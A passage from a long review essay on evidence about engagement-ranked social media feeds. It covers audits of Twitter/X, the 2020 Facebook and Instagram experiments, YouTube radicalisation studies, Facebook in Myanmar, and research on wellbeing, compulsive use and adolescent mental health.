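| Author angry | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% |
| Reader wants tweets like it | 60% | 56% |
| Reader does not want tweets like it | 16% | 22% |

Users rated the political tweets the algorithm chose 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed, though more than half of the algorithm's political tweets were of a kind readers said they wanted. Across all tweets, the algorithm did slightly better than the chronological feed (0.06 SD), and 13% of the tweets in each feed were unwanted. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm kept people on the platform longer, so the extra time came with almost no gain in how much people said they valued the tweets.

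The algorithm also did not hide opposing views. Among left-leaning participants, the share of political tweets that leaned right doubled from 8% to 16%, while among right-leaning participants, the share that leaned left stayed at 21%.

The sample was younger and more Democratic (56% against 43%) than Twitter's American users in a 2020 national election survey. Tweets by Elon Musk appeared 1,387 times in the algorithm's selections, about 8% of the total, and 151 times in the chronological ones. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the allegation was true, the audit measured the combined effect of engagement ranking and the owner's intervention, and these figures don't show how much of the anger came from each.

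### Values in the X feed

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared what X promotes with what its users care about in life. Their August study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, prompted Nikita Bier's comments on ragebait. In September and October 2024, 715 participants reported how important they found each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security. A browser extension collected their For You feeds and their feeds of followed accounts. A language model trained on human judgements identified the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

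They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the feeds. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, at 0.302. The algorithm's promotion of those posts ran slightly against users' values, at −0.150. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a second, preregistered study, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. Posts expressing conformity, security and tradition gained the most prominence from the algorithm, while posts expressing care for others lost prominence.

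The correlation of −0.150 is weak, and it describes the algorithm's effect on the feed rather than the feed as a whole. The accounts people followed already matched their values, so the algorithm can shift a feed away from those values and the feed can still reflect them overall. The estimate also excludes posts from accounts they didn't follow.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the gap between engagement and users' values. The posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlations were close to zero, at −0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans. Because the ranking formula gave replies so much weight, someone who argues with an objectionable post, like the taunt in the earlier example, may cause the model to show more posts like it.

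The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, the study found that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures do not support this for likes and reposts, which make up most of the engagement it recorded. The data also predate the bonus X gave to replies between friends, so they cannot show how the current feed behaves.

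*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people reorder their feeds according to values they chose. The new order had no correlation with the engagement ranking, as one would expect if that ranking did not factor in those values. The result does not suggest that the ranking worked against them.

### What people's answers cannot settle

All these comparisons rely on what people say, and people may give answers that make them look good. Someone who tells a researcher they want less political anger may miss it when it's gone. For this reason, economists usually trust behaviour more than what people say. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, both Democrats and Republicans also thought X's algorithm promoted values a little closer to their own than it did, so asking users whether their feed suits them would have missed part of the mismatch.

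What users say they value also depends on how they are asked. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), researchers asked young adults which posts an ideal feed should prioritize. Participants distinguished these from the posts that draw the most engagement. They also thought about the balance of the whole feed, weighed trustworthiness against relevance, and considered what other people ought to see. A platform that asks "do you want more posts like this?" about one post at a time would learn little about these considerations, so its survey could support a different ranking even if the same person answered both surveys honestly.

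Even if users accurately report what they want, a feed based on their answers might be worse for other people. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked by stated preference, using the ten tweets each participant most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It contained less anger and less partisanship than Twitter's selection. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common.

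This result may not hold on a real platform, which has many more posts to choose from, perhaps including civil ones by opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the simulated feed contained much less hostility without showing readers more of their own side. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein called the prospect of feeds that only echo people's values "very scary and dark", but guessed that many people care about seeing a range of views.

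### From a poor measure to harm

The audits give good evidence that engagement is an imperfect measure of what users say they want, and that on one platform it was least accurate for political posts. These findings concern the feed's objective, and showing harm would also require evidence of how the posts it selects affect people. A reader may feel worse about their political opponents just after reading a tweet but recover by the next day, and only experiments that follow people for weeks can show whether such reactions last.

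The comparison with a chronological feed could overstate or understate the algorithm's effect. Milli and colleagues had people assess every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past, which may have exaggerated the effect on their feelings. But the algorithm also influences whom people follow and rewards provocative posts, so it partly shapes the chronological feed too. If writers have learned to be angrier because angry posts spread, both feeds are angrier than they would otherwise be, and comparing them understates the algorithm's effect.

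A chronological feed is also a modest standard of comparison. Vendrov and Nixon argued for better recommenders partly because of benefits that no current feed provides, and these audits cannot estimate those benefits. The simulated feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's algorithm had already selected half of them for engagement.

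## What feed experiments show about politics

Rohin Shah checked the four sources that Vendrov and Nixon cited as evidence that recommender systems cause harm. Two were news articles, one was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about phones reducing people's cognitive capacity. Shah asked why anyone would blame recommender systems for that last effect when email could just as easily be the cause. Vendrov came to agree with Shah, which led to the essay's October 2021 note.

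The question about email applies to nearly every claim about feeds and politics. Suppose a platform's heaviest users hold the most extreme opinions. The ranking may have changed their minds, or they may have held those opinions before they joined, or picked them up from friends whose posts any feed would have shown them.

### Isolating the ranker

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Analysts who counted such clicks had estimated that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity. But someone buying winter gloves might well have searched for a hat anyway, and the recommender causes only the visits that would not have happened without it. Similarly, a person who clicks on a recommended conspiracy video might have looked for it anyway.

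Researchers have tried several comparisons, each of which leaves something out.

| Comparison | What a difference would reveal | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users and light users | Use and opinions go together | Which came first |
| People paid to quit a platform and people who stay | The effect of the whole platform | How much of it comes from ranking |
| People assigned a ranked feed and people assigned a chronological one | The effect of ranking on the person who sees it | Its effect on what everyone else posts |
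| Bots that follow recommendations and bots that copy a real user | What the recommender adds to the user's own choices | Whether anyone's opinions change |

The best evidence on politics comes from experiments that randomly assign people a feed. Random assignment removes self-selection, because groups formed by chance start out alike on average.

### The 2020 Meta experiments

The largest feed experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics designed them with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could refuse a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they published.

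In the main experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, some got a chronological feed and the others kept the ranked one. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less content that was uncivil or hateful, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

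The researchers detected no differences in participants' opinions on issues, political knowledge or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

Other experiments in the project produced similar results. When the researchers removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds, they saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Their attitudes stayed the same, but they knew less about current events, because most reshared news came from trustworthy sources. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* recounts that showing people less content from those who agreed with them politically did not change attitudes either. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment that hid political advertisements from random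 subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the election. This had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or views of the candidates. The result is less surprising given that campaigns aimed most presidential advertisements at their own supporters, often to ask for money.

So many null results make it unlikely that a few months of a different Facebook feed would have changed most Americans' politics much in 2020. But a chronological feed is a strange alternative on Facebook. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that it mixes in posts from every group a person belongs to and does nothing to limit posts from people who post constantly. The experiment, like the audits of Twitter, cannot show what a better ranker would have done.

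### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

While the experiment was running, Meta changed its ranked feed around the election by introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" measures meant to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation.

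Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a different set of Meta's data to track news views over a longer period. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than usual. The experiment by Guess and colleagues ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so the two periods overlapped for about seven weeks.

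If the emergency measures had caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, they would account for roughly half of the ranked feed's advantage. Without them, its share of untrustworthy content would have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's, instead of 40.9% lower. The true correction could be smaller, because the measures covered only part of the experiment and a surge in election misinformation may have distorted the 24% estimate. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

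Meta replied that it had been open about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions but stressed that they applied only to the ranking in use at the time, so neither side claims that the study describes Facebook's ordinary feed.

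The dispute casts less doubt on the finding about attitudes. The emergency measures probably widened the difference in untrustworthy content between the two groups, yet the groups' attitudes did not diverge. Opposite effects may have cancelled out, since the chronological group saw more untrustworthy content but less incivility. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that other results from the experiment might not replicate under normal conditions.

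### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment could test only what happens when people lose a ranked feed, because everyone in it started with one. In 2023, X let users choose between its ranked feed, For You, and a chronological feed, Following. Enough people had chosen Following to make it possible to test what happens when people gain a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both changes at once, without X's cooperation.

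The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

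To estimate the effect of switching the algorithm on, the researchers compared people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on the chronological feed. They estimated the effect of switching it off in the same way, among people who had started on the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with statistically significant ones in bold. For political attitudes, a positive number means a conservative shift.

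| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | **0.14** | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | **0.11** | 0.04 |
| Belief that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | **0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **0.12** | 0.01 |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | **0.12** | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
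| Low wellbeing | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. In the first group, 40.9% were hostile towards Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% in the second. These differences are modest, but they came after only seven weeks and a change to one setting.

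The positive result comes from about 1,200 people, 580 who switched the algorithm on and 626 who did not. The 95% confidence interval for the index runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be barely noticeable or nearly twice the estimate. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the effect, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. The estimate for switching the algorithm off comes from about 3,760 people and is more precise. It rules out a shift back towards liberal positions as large as the shift away from them when the algorithm was switched on.

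### Why switching off might change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because people keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts by political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%) and fewer by news organizations (11.3% versus 26.7%). Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in both feeds, so opinion shifted without conservative posts dominating the feed.

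People who switched the algorithm on began to follow different accounts. At the end of the study, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also followed more activists, and the increase came entirely from conservative ones. The researchers then compared what each group would see in a chronological feed, and found that those who had used the algorithm would see 60% more posts by conservative accounts. So if these people turned the algorithm off again, they would still see much of what it had introduced them to.

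This suggests a different reading of the Meta result. The Facebook users in that experiment had used a ranked feed for years. If it had influenced whom they followed and what they thought, three months without it might not have undone that influence. Switching the algorithm off, the one change both experiments tested, did not change X users' politics either. The mechanism might also explain why quitting Facebook entirely, which cuts people off from the accounts they follow, reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment.

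None of this proves that Facebook's ranker changed anyone's politics. Gauthier and colleagues say that researchers still need to test what happens when people on other platforms switch an algorithm on. The effect could well be weaker on Facebook, where many people are connected to relatives and existing friends. The experiment also randomized which feed people saw, not which accounts they followed, so it did not directly test whether following new accounts caused the change in opinion. People who had chosen a chronological feed were older and better educated than other users, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not alter the results, but these people may also differ in traits that nobody measured, such as a desire for control, which might affect how they react to an unfamiliar feed.

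It is also unclear how much of the conservative tilt comes from engagement ranking. The study took place after Elon Musk bought the company, but about a year before he endorsed Trump. Earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. Walter Quattrociocchi sees the shift as a by-product of amplifying whatever holds attention, which happened to be conservative content in that time and place. He is one of four outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

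*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found a similar tilt. Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in For You than in the chronological feed, and polarizing posts were 32.3% more common. For You also showed more right-leaning content to both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, which one would not expect from a system that gives people more of what they agree with. The pattern could come from a deliberate setting, or from conservative posts attracting more reactions of every kind, including angry replies from opponents. The cause affects who could fix the problem, because better alignment research would not help if the owner wanted the tilt.

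People may disagree about whether the shift in opinion was harmful. Those who share the opinions in question may welcome it, and there was no detectable change in outcomes that people of all parties would consider harmful, such as unhappiness and hostility towards the other side. Affective polarization may be slow to change, though trials that re-ranked feeds to reduce it, such as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), did have an effect. The strongest reason for concern is the ranker's reach. Belén Laspra, another of the outside experts, notes that about 21% of American adults (some 54 to 55 million people) use X, and that journalists and politicians spread what happens there to the rest of public life. A small push in one direction, which no voter asked for, could affect the result of a close election.

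### YouTube and radicalisation

The most famous accusation against a recommender is that YouTube turns ordinary viewers into extremists. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to writers such as Zeynep Tufekci, who argued that YouTube's recommendations constantly "up the stakes". For this to be true, the recommender must offer more extreme videos than people would otherwise find, people must watch them, and watching must change their views. Most early research examined only what the recommender offered.

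*Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) covered 23 studies of YouTube and problematic content, of which 14 implicated the recommender, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. These counts don't settle whether the recommender is responsible, because many such studies recorded recommendations without testing what the same person would have watched without them. Such studies also disagree on basic points, including which way the recommendations lean politically. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) reports one audit, while another, described by Liu and colleagues, found a lean to the centre-right for all users.

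*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 "sock puppets", automated accounts that pose as users. The accounts received recommendations that matched their politics, and the match grew closer for right-leaning accounts as they kept watching. The recommended videos did not become meaningfully more extreme, but a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, mostly for right-leaning accounts. This is evidence of amplification, and the most serious evidence against YouTube in this group of studies. But sock puppets have no preferences, so the audit could not show what a real person with the same history would have chosen.

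Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used bots to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from users' own choices. From the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, they picked 125 viewing histories, most of them from people who watched far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had reason to treat them alike. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed simple rules, such as always taking the top recommendation or picking at random from the homepage. Any difference between the real person's path and the paths of the three rule-following bots reflects the person's own choices.

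The bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people did, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage. This suggests that YouTube's recommender moderates what partisan viewers watch. However, the records date from 2021 and 2022, and YouTube had overhauled its recommendations in 2019, after much of the criticism, so the results don't show that the criticism of the older system was wrong.

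In four experiments with 8,883 people, Liu and colleagues tested whether slanted recommendations change opinions. They built a copy of YouTube with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, viewers could choose among four recommendations. For some viewers, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others the sides were evenly split. In another experiment, they assigned people a series of videos that grew steadily more extreme.

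In the three experiments that let people choose what to watch, liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. But almost all the effects on their opinions were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments could have detected slightly larger effects, and did detect some among moderates when the researchers varied which side's video moderates saw first.

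The average session lasted 23 minutes, so we can learn little from these experiments about the effects of years of viewing. They also cannot rule out effects on a few susceptible people. This second limitation matters more here than in most research on persuasion, because only about 1% of the viewing histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled were mainly far-right, and it takes very few people to commit acts of violence. The studies are strong evidence against mass radicalisation, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that recommendations help radicalise a small number of people.

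### What experiments on individuals miss

All the experiments above change some people's feeds and leave everybody else's alone, so they miss any effect that ranking has on what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this effect builds up gradually, so public debate could be seriously damaged even if the effects on individual opinion are weak. The argument is sound, but it shows only that these experiments could miss such damage, not that the damage has occurred.

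One way to study the whole system is to simulate it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed in which users see only prominent accounts they have already retweeted. Engagement falls on average, though it rises in about a third of the months. It spreads more evenly across the accounts people already follow, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favour. A survey of individual opinions would not detect this change in who gets attention. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how people behave, and nobody has yet randomized an entire country's feed.

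### Facebook and violence in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Most internet users in Myanmar went online mainly through Facebook, where hatred of the Rohingya had spread for years. In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook a useful instrument for people seeking to spread hate, and called its response slow and ineffective. Later that year Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

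This is good evidence that people used Facebook to spread hatred and that the company moderated it badly. It does not show how much the ranking algorithm contributed compared with the rest of the platform. For example, soldiers secretly ran pages disguised as entertainment, which would also have reached their followers through a chronological feed. Amnesty International went further in 2022, alleging that Facebook's engagement-based algorithms had actively amplified anti-Rohingya content and contributed substantially to the atrocities.

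Facebook's ranker plausibly amplified hostile posts in Myanmar, because inflammatory posts attract reactions and the audits of X found that its ranker promoted hostile content. Showing that Facebook's ranker caused violence would also require evidence that people attacked or abandoned their neighbours because of posts they would not otherwise have seen. Myanmar had no comparison group. The UN mission complained that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in the country, and it called for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. The army had also driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and in the early 1990s, long before Facebook existed.

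How much the ranker contributed is therefore unknown, and could range from negligible to very important. Even a small share of responsibility for atrocities on this scale would outweigh every effect researchers have measured on American survey panels. Null results from the United States are poor evidence about a country in the middle of an ethnic conflict, with hardly any moderators who could read the language.

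### How the evidence has changed since 2021

Shah was right about the evidence that Vendrov and Nixon had. The most alarming claims of the period were that YouTube was radicalising large numbers of its viewers, and the studies best able to test those claims have since found little support for them.

But Shah was not convinced that feeds were harmless either, and the X experiment supports that caution. Its two groups differed only in the feed they were assigned, so it answers the question about email for one platform. It shows that a working feed algorithm can change political opinions, but there is still no good experimental evidence that ranking causes the harms the essay alleged, such as radicalisation. Hoang's claim that feeds are the top priority requires the harm to be large, and the case for a large political harm now depends mostly on places and effects that the experiments did not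 cover.

Later work has also supported Shah's warning that a well-meant change could as easily hurt as help. Regulators have considered encouraging chronological feeds, despite the drawbacks found in the Meta experiment.

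## What is known about wellbeing, compulsive use and children

Many critics of feeds worry less about politics than about lost hours, low mood and unhappy teenagers. The X experiment is one of the few that tested how ranking alone affects wellbeing, and it found no effect from switching the algorithm on or off. Most other experiments on wellbeing pay people to stop using a platform altogether.

### Paying people to quit

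In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks around the 2018 US midterm elections. In a sample of 1,637 people, deactivation reduced political polarization and raised subjective wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. Those who quit gained roughly an hour a day and reported spending more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They also knew less about the news. Weeks after they could return, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group.

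*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment from the 2020 Meta project. The participants were adults who used one of the platforms for at least 15 minutes a day. Researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five extra weeks away. Because both groups were asked to quit for a while, both knew the study was about quitting, which made it less likely that only one group would give the answers it thought the researchers wanted.

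Before and after, participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, from 0 (never) to 4 (all the time). The researchers combined the three answers into an index. In the table, positive effects on mood are improvements.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Emotional state index | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Happiness | 0.064 SD | 0.044 SD |
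| Depression | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
| Anxiety | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |
| Daily time on the platform | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Daily time on all phone apps | −9 minutes | No detectable change |

The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is significant on its own, but not after correcting for the 61 outcomes tested in the wider project. Both effects are small. Quitting Facebook would move someone from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the improvement was 0.038 points on the five-step scale, as if 3.8% of people had gone from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". That is about 1% of the scale's range, close to the 1% loss of wellbeing assumed in some estimates of the harm from feeds. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average,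 four to seven times as much.

Seven earlier experiments, each lasting at least a week, had an average effect of 0.11 SD when weighted by precision. The largest estimate, 0.47 SD, came from a one-week trial with only 140 people. Effects often shrink as samples grow, and the 2020 experiment had about 20 times as many participants as the largest of the seven.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and everyone who took part was willing to give up a platform for $25 a week. The study therefore excludes people who were unwilling to do so, perhaps including the most compulsive users. An average can also hide large differences between people. An effect of 0.04 standard deviations could mean that nearly everyone felt very slightly better, or that 4% of people improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed.

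### What else people give up when they quit

Experiments in which people deactivate Instagram don't isolate the effect of ranking, because participants lose friends' photographs, notifications, advertisements and the endless scroll along with the ranked feed. Some of these may be good for them. Suppose ranking lowers a person's mood by 0.10 SD and contact with friends raises it by 0.04 SD. Quitting would then improve their mood by 0.06 SD, which understates the harm from ranking. The experiment could produce the same result if ranking had no effect and all the harm came from people comparing themselves with friends.

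The effect of quitting also depends on what people do instead. Phone-tracking data showed that people who quit Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, and people who quit Instagram spent all of it on other apps. These included TikTok, YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, which have their own recommender systems. The Instagram experiment therefore mostly compared Instagram with its rivals. If every ranked feed were equally harmful, this comparison could miss the harm completely.

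Some of the best evidence that social media can harm mental health comes from Facebook before it had a news feed. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the site's staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 to estimate its effect on students' mental health. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they found that Facebook worsened it by 0.085 standard deviations, which they attributed largely to unfavourable comparisons with other students. A feed algorithm could not have caused this effect, but a modern ranker could make such comparisons worse by picking out the most enviable posts.

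### Scrolling for longer than intended

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, moreish content keeps people scrolling after their reflective self wants to stop. Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated how much this happens in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

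The researchers paid one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that using these apps is partly a habit that weakens when people use them less. Another group wasn't paid to cut back but could set daily limits on their phones. They used the apps for 22 minutes a day less over 12 weeks. The researchers took this as evidence of a self-control problem, because someone who always scrolled exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to set a binding limit.

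They put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That figure does not measure lost wellbeing, but overuse on this scale could be harmful even when people enjoy most of their time on an app, as the invented feeds in the earlier table illustrate.

"Addiction" here means habit combined with poor self-control, not a diagnosis. The World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder but no equivalent for social media, and most people who scroll longer than they intend have nothing like a drug dependency.

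The estimate also gives no separate figure for ranking. Endless scroll removes the stopping point at the bottom of a page, autoplay starts the next video, and notifications bring people back. Ranking makes whatever comes next harder to resist. These features work together, since few people would scroll endlessly through dull posts, and people might spend less time on a gripping feed if it stopped every 20 posts. Removing either ranking or endless scroll could eliminate much of the same overuse, so there may be no single correct way to calculate how much each contributes.

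### Platforms that users would rather did not exist

People may also use a platform because everyone else does. Economists usually measure a product's value to someone by how much that person would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, object that this measure mixes the pleasure of using a product with the disadvantage of being left out. A student who quits TikTok while her friends stay may miss the jokes and plans they share there, so she would demand more money to quit.

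They asked college students about TikTok and Instagram in three steps:

1. How much would you need to deactivate your account for four weeks while other students keep theirs?
2. How much would you need if the researchers were also paying the other participating students at your university to deactivate?
3. Would you want all the participating students, including you, to deactivate? How much would you pay to make that happen, or how much would you need to accept it?

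The first question gives the standard measure. The second shows how the value of a person's account changes when their friends leave. The third measures the value of the platform as a whole, which can be negative. The researchers also asked students without accounts the third question, because the standard measure ignores them. Students had a financial reason to answer truthfully because the researchers could carry out the students' choices.

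In a 2023 working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that users would need to be paid an average of $59 to stop using TikTok for four weeks and $47 to stop using Instagram. By this standard measure, both platforms appeared valuable. But the same users would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. Non-users would have paid $67 and $39, respectively. By this second measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

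These figures come from students thinking about four weeks without an app, and students may be unusually sensitive to being left out. Some may also have wanted to stop other people from wasting time, rather than to be free of the app themselves. Even so, the result seriously weakens the case for inferring benefit from use, because people can open an app every day, refuse to give it up for $50 and still wish it had never been built.

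The trap depends on peers, so changing the ranking would not remove it. A student who left a chronological TikTok would still miss what friends were talking about. A better feed would make time on the app more worthwhile, but if it also attracted more students, it would make staying away harder. Collective remedies, such as a school or a group of parents agreeing on a rule, are more natural because no single user can escape the trap by quitting.

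### The dispute over adolescents

Rates of depression and anxiety among teenagers rose in the United States and several other countries from the early 2010s, especially among girls. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause. He says they displaced sleep, play and time with friends in person, fragmented children's attention and exposed girls in particular to constant comparison. The timing fits, and Haidt thinks other explanations, such as the 2008 financial crisis, fit poorly because the rise continued as economies recovered and appeared in several countries at once.

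The psychologist Candice Odgers disputed this in a 2024 review of the book for *Nature*. She wrote that researchers had looked for large effects of the kind Haidt describes and found a mix of no effects, small effects and inconsistent ones. She argued that studies following young people over time tend to suggest that those who already have mental health problems turn to social media more. She also pointed to other possible causes of poor mental health in the United States, including violence, discrimination and economic hardship.

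Researchers disagree partly about how to read the same surveys. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Jean Twenge, Haidt and others replied that this figure combined social media with television and other technology, and girls with boys. When they looked only at girls and social media, they found correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.20. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so theirs would explain about 2% to 4% of the variation in girls' wellbeing, which is several times Orben and Przybylski's figure but still a small share.

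In a 2022 study, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues found that using social media more than usual predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged roughly 11 to 13 and boys aged roughly 14 to 15. An average over all adolescents would dilute any effect confined to those ages.

Some newer evidence favours Haidt's view of cause and effect. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above their own usual level, depressive symptoms tended to rise in the following year, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Odgers described the reverse order, in which symptoms come first.

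But the 2020 deactivation experiment gives a reason to distrust studies of this kind. Allcott and colleagues also applied the usual non-experimental methods to their participants, comparing different people and following the same people over time, and checked the results against the experiment. The non-experimental estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. The participants were adults, so the same might not hold for children. If it does, it weakens the survey evidence on both sides, including Nagata's result and the sensitive ages that Orben and Przybylski found.

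Trials are more informative, but they disagree and few involve children. Przybylski and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to take a day off social media and found no benefit. In 2025 Elombe Calvert and colleagues reported that symptoms of depression fell by about a quarter among 18- to 24-year-olds who took a week off, but participants chose whether to take the break instead of being randomly assigned. Haidt argues that very short breaks are a poor test because people may feel withdrawal before they feel any benefit.

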